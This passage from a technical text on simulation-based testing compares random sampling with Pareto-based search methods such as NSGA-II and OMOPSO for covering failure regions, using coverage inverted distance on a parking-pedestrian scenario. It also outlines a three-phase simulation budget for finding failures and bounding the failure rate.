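Feng and colleagues could detect this error because they had also run 234 million tests in natural traffic. At the measured rate, those tests contain about 37 crashes. That is enough to check the overall crash rate to within about a third, but not to confirm the rate of an uncommon type of crash. A much safer car would crash too rarely for even this check to be feasible.

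### Covering the whole failure set

Sorokin and colleagues used the coverage inverted distance (CID) to measure how well a method covers the failure set. They first mapped the failure set by simulating a fine grid of inputs and keeping those that failed. CID is the average distance from each failure on the map to the nearest failure the method found, so lower is better.

Suppose the map has failures at 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. A method that finds 50 failures, all at 0.1, has distances of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8, which average to a CID of 0.4. A method that finds only two, at 0.2 and 0.8, has a CID of 0.05.

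In the parking scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle. The inputs set the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and when the pedestrian starts to walk. The guided methods searched for inputs that brought the pedestrian close to the front of the car and made the car fast at that moment. A simulation counted as a failure if both the distance and the speed passed a threshold. Besides NSGA-II, Sorokin and colleagues tested OMOPSO, which moves a swarm of inputs through the space, and a version of NSGA-II modified for diversity. Each method had ten runs of 2,000 simulations, and all failures found during a run counted.

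| Definition of failure | Share of grid that fails | Random | OMOPSO | NSGA-II | Diversified NSGA-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 3.6% | 0.073 | 0.106 | 0.231 | 0.153 |
| Middle | 0.6% | 0.171 | 0.326 | 0.338 | 0.243 |
| Strictest | 0.4% | 0.272 | 0.451 | 0.438 | 0.313 |

Random sampling has the best average in every row, but its lead shrinks as failures become rarer. Under the strictest definition, its advantage over NSGA-II is not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Its advantage over the diversified version is significant only under the loosest definition.

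The other test system was a network that classifies handwritten digits. Random sampling covered its failures significantly better than all three guided methods under every definition. However, failures were easy to find because between 18% and 27% of the grid failed. The test also had no closed loop, since the classifier does not control anything.

CID also suits uniform sampling. Each failure region counts in proportion to its volume, so a small, separate region hardly affects the average. If a region holds 1% of the mapped failures and a method misses it by a distance of 1, CID rises by only 0.01, even though the failures there may have a separate cause. CID cannot be computed for most real systems because it requires a map of the failures, which took 15,625 simulations for just three inputs.

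On the parking system, NSGA-II took 1.5 to 4.5 iterations on average to find a first failure, compared with 5 to 10 for random sampling. The size of this lead is doubtful because, if an iteration is a batch of 40 simulations for both methods, random sampling should need only one or two iterations under the loosest definition of failure, not the five that Sorokin and colleagues report.

### Why optimisers cluster

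NSGA-II and OMOPSO search for Pareto-optimal inputs, where no alternative is better on one objective without being worse on another. When the two objectives are distance and speed, the results of these inputs form a curve, called the Pareto front, while the failing results fill an area. With m objectives, the front has at most m − 1 dimensions and lies inside a failure region with m dimensions. Sorokin and colleagues argue that a search that converges on the front cannot cover the failure region.

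In the parking example, the optimiser drops a slow collision once it finds a faster one at the same distance. The slow collision may have a different cause, so an engineer would want to see both.

The same argument applies to a search that minimizes a single robustness value. The front is then one number, the lowest robustness, and often a single input produces it. A search that continues after the first failure tends to test inputs close to that one.

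This reasoning describes where a search ends up, but a search may pass through much of the failure region on the way. The experiments matter because they count every failure found. The argument is also weaker for requirements with flat robustness, such as the gear requirements, because the optimal inputs may then fill a volume. Even then, nothing makes an ordinary optimiser spread out over that volume.

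### Search methods built for diversity

The diversified NSGA-II has a third objective, which rewards inputs that are far from those found earlier. It also replaces some of the worst inputs in each generation with random ones. The dimension argument applies less well to this method because it assumes a fixed front. Here, an input loses value once the search has been nearby, so the front keeps moving. In the experiments, these changes closed about half of the gap to random sampling on average, but the method never did better than random sampling.

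Other methods don't use Pareto optimisation. Novelty search rewards inputs only for differing from earlier ones, while illumination search divides the possible test characteristics into cells and tries to fill each one. Sorokin and colleagues tested neither method because they were studying Pareto methods, and their theoretical argument doesn't apply to either. Their results therefore don't show that random sampling covers failures better than every kind of guided search.

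Earlier comparisons disagree about whether random sampling or a genetic algorithm produces more diverse results. Ebadi and colleagues found that a genetic algorithm produced more diverse failures than random sampling, while Humeniuk and colleagues found that random sampling produced more diverse tests than NSGA-II, which is also a genetic algorithm. The studies measured diversity differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Ebadi and colleagues used the average distance between failures, which is high when failures form two tight clusters at opposite ends of the space, even if everything in between is uncovered.

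Pareto search has an advantage when the tester wants the Pareto front itself. *TESTNAV* (2026) looks for combinations of input disturbances that damage a system's performance most while changing the input least. It scored each method by how completely the method recovered the best trade-offs between these two goals as the budget grew. In a case with a broad front, Pareto search scored 0.704 and random search 0.510.

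### A combined procedure for 1,500 simulations

A team often wants to find a first failure, roughly estimate the failure rate and learn what the failure set looks like, all from one simulation budget. It can divide the simulations into three phases. The numbers here are only an illustration.

| Phase | Simulations | What the tester may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Random, over the whole input space | 300 | An estimate of p, or an upper bound |
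| Guided search | up to 700 | That a failure exists |
| Local random, around the failures found | 500 | How much of that region fails, and a lower bound on p |

The random phase shows whether guided search is worth running. For a requirement like AT2 in the free format, where a random draw fails with probability p = 0.13, 300 draws would produce about 40 failures. The tester can then skip the guided search and use the remaining 1,200 simulations for more random draws, which improve the estimate of p and spread over the failure set. If only one draw fails, p could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.018, but the tester already has a failure and can move on to the local phase.

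If all 300 draws pass, the failure probability p is at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, and guided search is the sensible next step. The search can start from the random inputs with the lowest robustness. If it finds a failure early, the tester can restart it far from that failure to look for a different kind.

For the local phase, suppose the input is a throttle with four control points between 0 and 100, and guided search finds a failure with all four above 90. The tester defines a box around it, from 80 to 100 at each point, which covers 0.2⁴ or 0.16% of the input space. If 150 of 500 uniform draws from the box fail, about 30% of the box fails, with a 95% interval of 26% to 34%. Multiplying the low end by 0.0016 shows that p is at least about 0.0004. The random phase has already shown that p is probably below 0.01. If the tester had spread those 500 draws over the whole space, they would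 have found a failure in this box in only about one of every four such tests.

The tester must fix the box before drawing from it. If the failures cluster near one side, the failing region probably extends past that side, and the tester should choose a larger box and make fresh draws. If two failures are far apart, the tester should use a separate box for each and add their contributions to p. To estimate the failure rate in use, the tester should draw from the operational distribution in both the random and local phases, then multiply the share of draws from the box that fail by the probability that an input in service falls inside the box.

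A box only roughly outlines a failure region. *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (2024) uses a classifier to fit a boundary between failing and passing inputs. A tester who samples inside such a boundary also needs to know how much of the input space it encloses. The tester can estimate this share by running the classifier on random points, without running the simulator.

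If the guided search uses all 700 simulations and finds no failures, there is no region to sample, so the tester can spend the last 500 on random draws from the whole space. If those pass too, the 800 random passes lower the bound on p from 0.01 to about 0.004. The 700 guided simulations don't count towards this bound.
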